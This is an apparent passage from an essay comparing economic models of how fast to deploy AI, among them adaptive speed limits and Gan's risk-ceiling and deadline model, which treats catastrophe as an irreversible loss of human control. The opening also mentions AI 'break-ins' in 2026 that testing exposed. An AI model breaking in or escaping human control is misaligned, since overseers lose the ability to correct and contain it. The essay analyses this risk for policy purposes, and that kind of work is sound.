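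Each model fits some of AI's dangers. Gans is probably right about jobs and schools, where the damage is gradual and governments can respond. His argument is weaker for extinction, because nobody can observe that harm and then reverse the decision. Use can still reveal smaller warnings, such as the break-ins of 2026. Nobody would have learned from those if the models had stayed switched off, but the companies didn't need a general release either, because tests exposed the behavior. Developers can learn a great deal from the small amount of use that testing involves, so the choice between waiting and wide adoption is less stark than either model suggests.

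### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator may not know whether learning by scaling up a technology matters more than learning as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways. In each period the company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back down. The regulator learns too, but never more than the company, and doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

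Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is more willing to gamble than society is, for example because it gets all of the gains but suffers only half of the harm. They prove that the regulator can then get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps scale in each period at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself. The regulator revises the cap as new information arrives.

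The proof relies on the fact that no company can go faster than the cap, and one that chooses to go slower has presumably learned something worrying. If the news worries a company that likes to gamble, it should worry everyone else more. The company's private knowledge can therefore only make things better than the regulator expected. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result still holds if time also lets people make the technology safer.

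This is a good argument for choosing a cap over a tax or a fixed timetable, but it doesn't determine what the cap should be. That depends on the regulator's view of the danger, and could range from near zero for a very worried regulator to too high to matter for one who thinks AI is almost certainly safe. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. The model has only one company, with no rival outside the regulator's reach.

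### Two promises and one unknown

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents the most detailed model of pacing. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The risk ceiling caps the hazard of catastrophe in each month. Under the deadline, no level of AI capability may arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed, because a rival might otherwise take the lead.

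Gan follows a leading AI company from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when it beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and it divides that power among three uses: 45% serves customers, 50% goes to research that makes AI more capable, and 5% goes to safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is:

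hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The term h is the current model's state risk, k is its step risk, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Safety knowledge gained with today's models continues to reduce the hazard from later ones.

Nobody knows how much protection safety research provides. In Gan's central case, a month of safety research using the usual 5% of the company's computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Using all of the computing power would make safety research only 2.74 times as fast, because extra effort has diminishing returns.

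The final model would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling of 4.9% a month, so the company must halve it about 5.8 times. If the company devotes everything to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as in the central case, no policy can keep both promises.

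That minimum leaves no computing power for building better AI. Gan therefore proposes "learn-then-replay". For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can advance at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. Gan leaves the question open for productivity between 57% and 69%.

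| Policy | Safety productivity | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then a mix of safety and customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the 13% loss looks modest only because full service resumes for the rest of the five years. Under the policy in the last row, customers lose less overall, but they still lose about half of the first two years' services. A regulator can choose that policy only with good evidence that safety research works as well as in the central case, so better measurements of safety research would be very valuable to customers.

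Slowing down can raise the risk in this model. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the share of computing power for capability research raises it by 5.4 percentage points in one of Gan's examples, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. In the central case, a one-year pause with extra safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of early knowledge later becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is month 9, though a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

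### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% and most of the other key inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan says they are not estimates. They include the 18 months, the one year a rival would need to catch up, and a guess that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to 40%. Gan derived the productivity of safety research, 8.3% a month, from that 40% by treating the regime as a one-year pause, so the rate is based on a forecast rather than on observation. Other inputs, such as how computing power is divided, are illustrative.

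Many people think 75% is much too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. A lower figure reduces the hazard and the matching ceiling by the same proportion, so each policy still needs the same productivity. But it does affect whether each policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, though a catastrophe would probably end the services too. A rough calculation can combine them. At full speed, customers have a 25% chance of getting the full five years of services. With a year of learning, they have a 92% chance of getting 87% of them, or about 80% on average, more than three times as much. This policy removes about 94% of the total hazard. If the risk at full speed were only 14%, the same reduction would bring it to about 1%, and customers would expect roughly 86% of the services either way. Below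 14%, they would expect fewer services over the five years with the policy than without it. But almost everyone would also count the harm to people and everything after the fifth year, and a much smaller risk would then be enough to justify the policy.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models measure the benefit of AI as income or services, but the argument against slowing AI is mainly about cures. Counting longer lives as a benefit makes delay more harmful, as Jones's second model shows. Under Gan's policy, medical researchers would lose all access to the company's AI for 30 months. If they had no other AI to use, about 6.4 million lives would be lost, the same as the earlier estimate for a two-and-a-half-year wait for federal rules. That estimate assumes AI would make medicine advance 1.7 times as fast and eventually prevent 10% of deaths.

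This is a terrible loss of life, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 0.08 percentage points would save as many lives. With a tenfold speedup and half of all deaths prevented, the reduction would have to be about 0.85 points. So including cures makes delay look worse, but it overturns Gan's result only if the policy removes very little risk. Losing control of AI might leave many people alive, in which case the policy would have to remove more risk to save as many lives.

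The second omission has the opposite effect. The models don't let faster research make other fields more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner's model does include a growing danger, but it comes from an economy that AI already runs. Jones's formula can show how much this omission matters, because it treats a death from an engineered virus like any other. With γ = 2, an AI that halves the death rate justifies a risk of up to 29%. If faster biology also adds new dangers that kill an average of 0.25% of people a year, the limit drops to 17%. If they kill 0.5% a year, they cancel the entire health benefit and the limit returns to 4.9%. At 0.6%, the limit is practically zero, even with 10% growth.

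AI might also protect people from other dangers. If it removed an existing danger of 0.1% a year and added none, the limit would rise from 29% to about 34%. Growiec and Prettner say it isn't clear in advance whether AI would raise or lower the other risks of extinction, and they consider both possibilities. In Gan's model, danger from misuse would favor a pause at the start over one near the end, because research on controlling AI does little to stop a person from misusing it, and the stronger models available during a late pause would be more useful to that person.

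Jones and the others also assume that AI greatly speeds up growth, but bottlenecks could prevent this. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 4%, the risk worth accepting for faster growth alone would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, and delaying AI would sacrifice less.

Rivals are a reason to delay less, at least for a country acting alone. Only Gan's model accounts for them, using a fixed limit of 12 months. With a six-month limit, the minimum productivity for keeping both promises would rise from 57% to 72% of the central case, and learn-then-replay would need 91% instead of 69%. If rivals agreed to slow down too and the limit became two years, the minimum for keeping both promises would fall to 41%.
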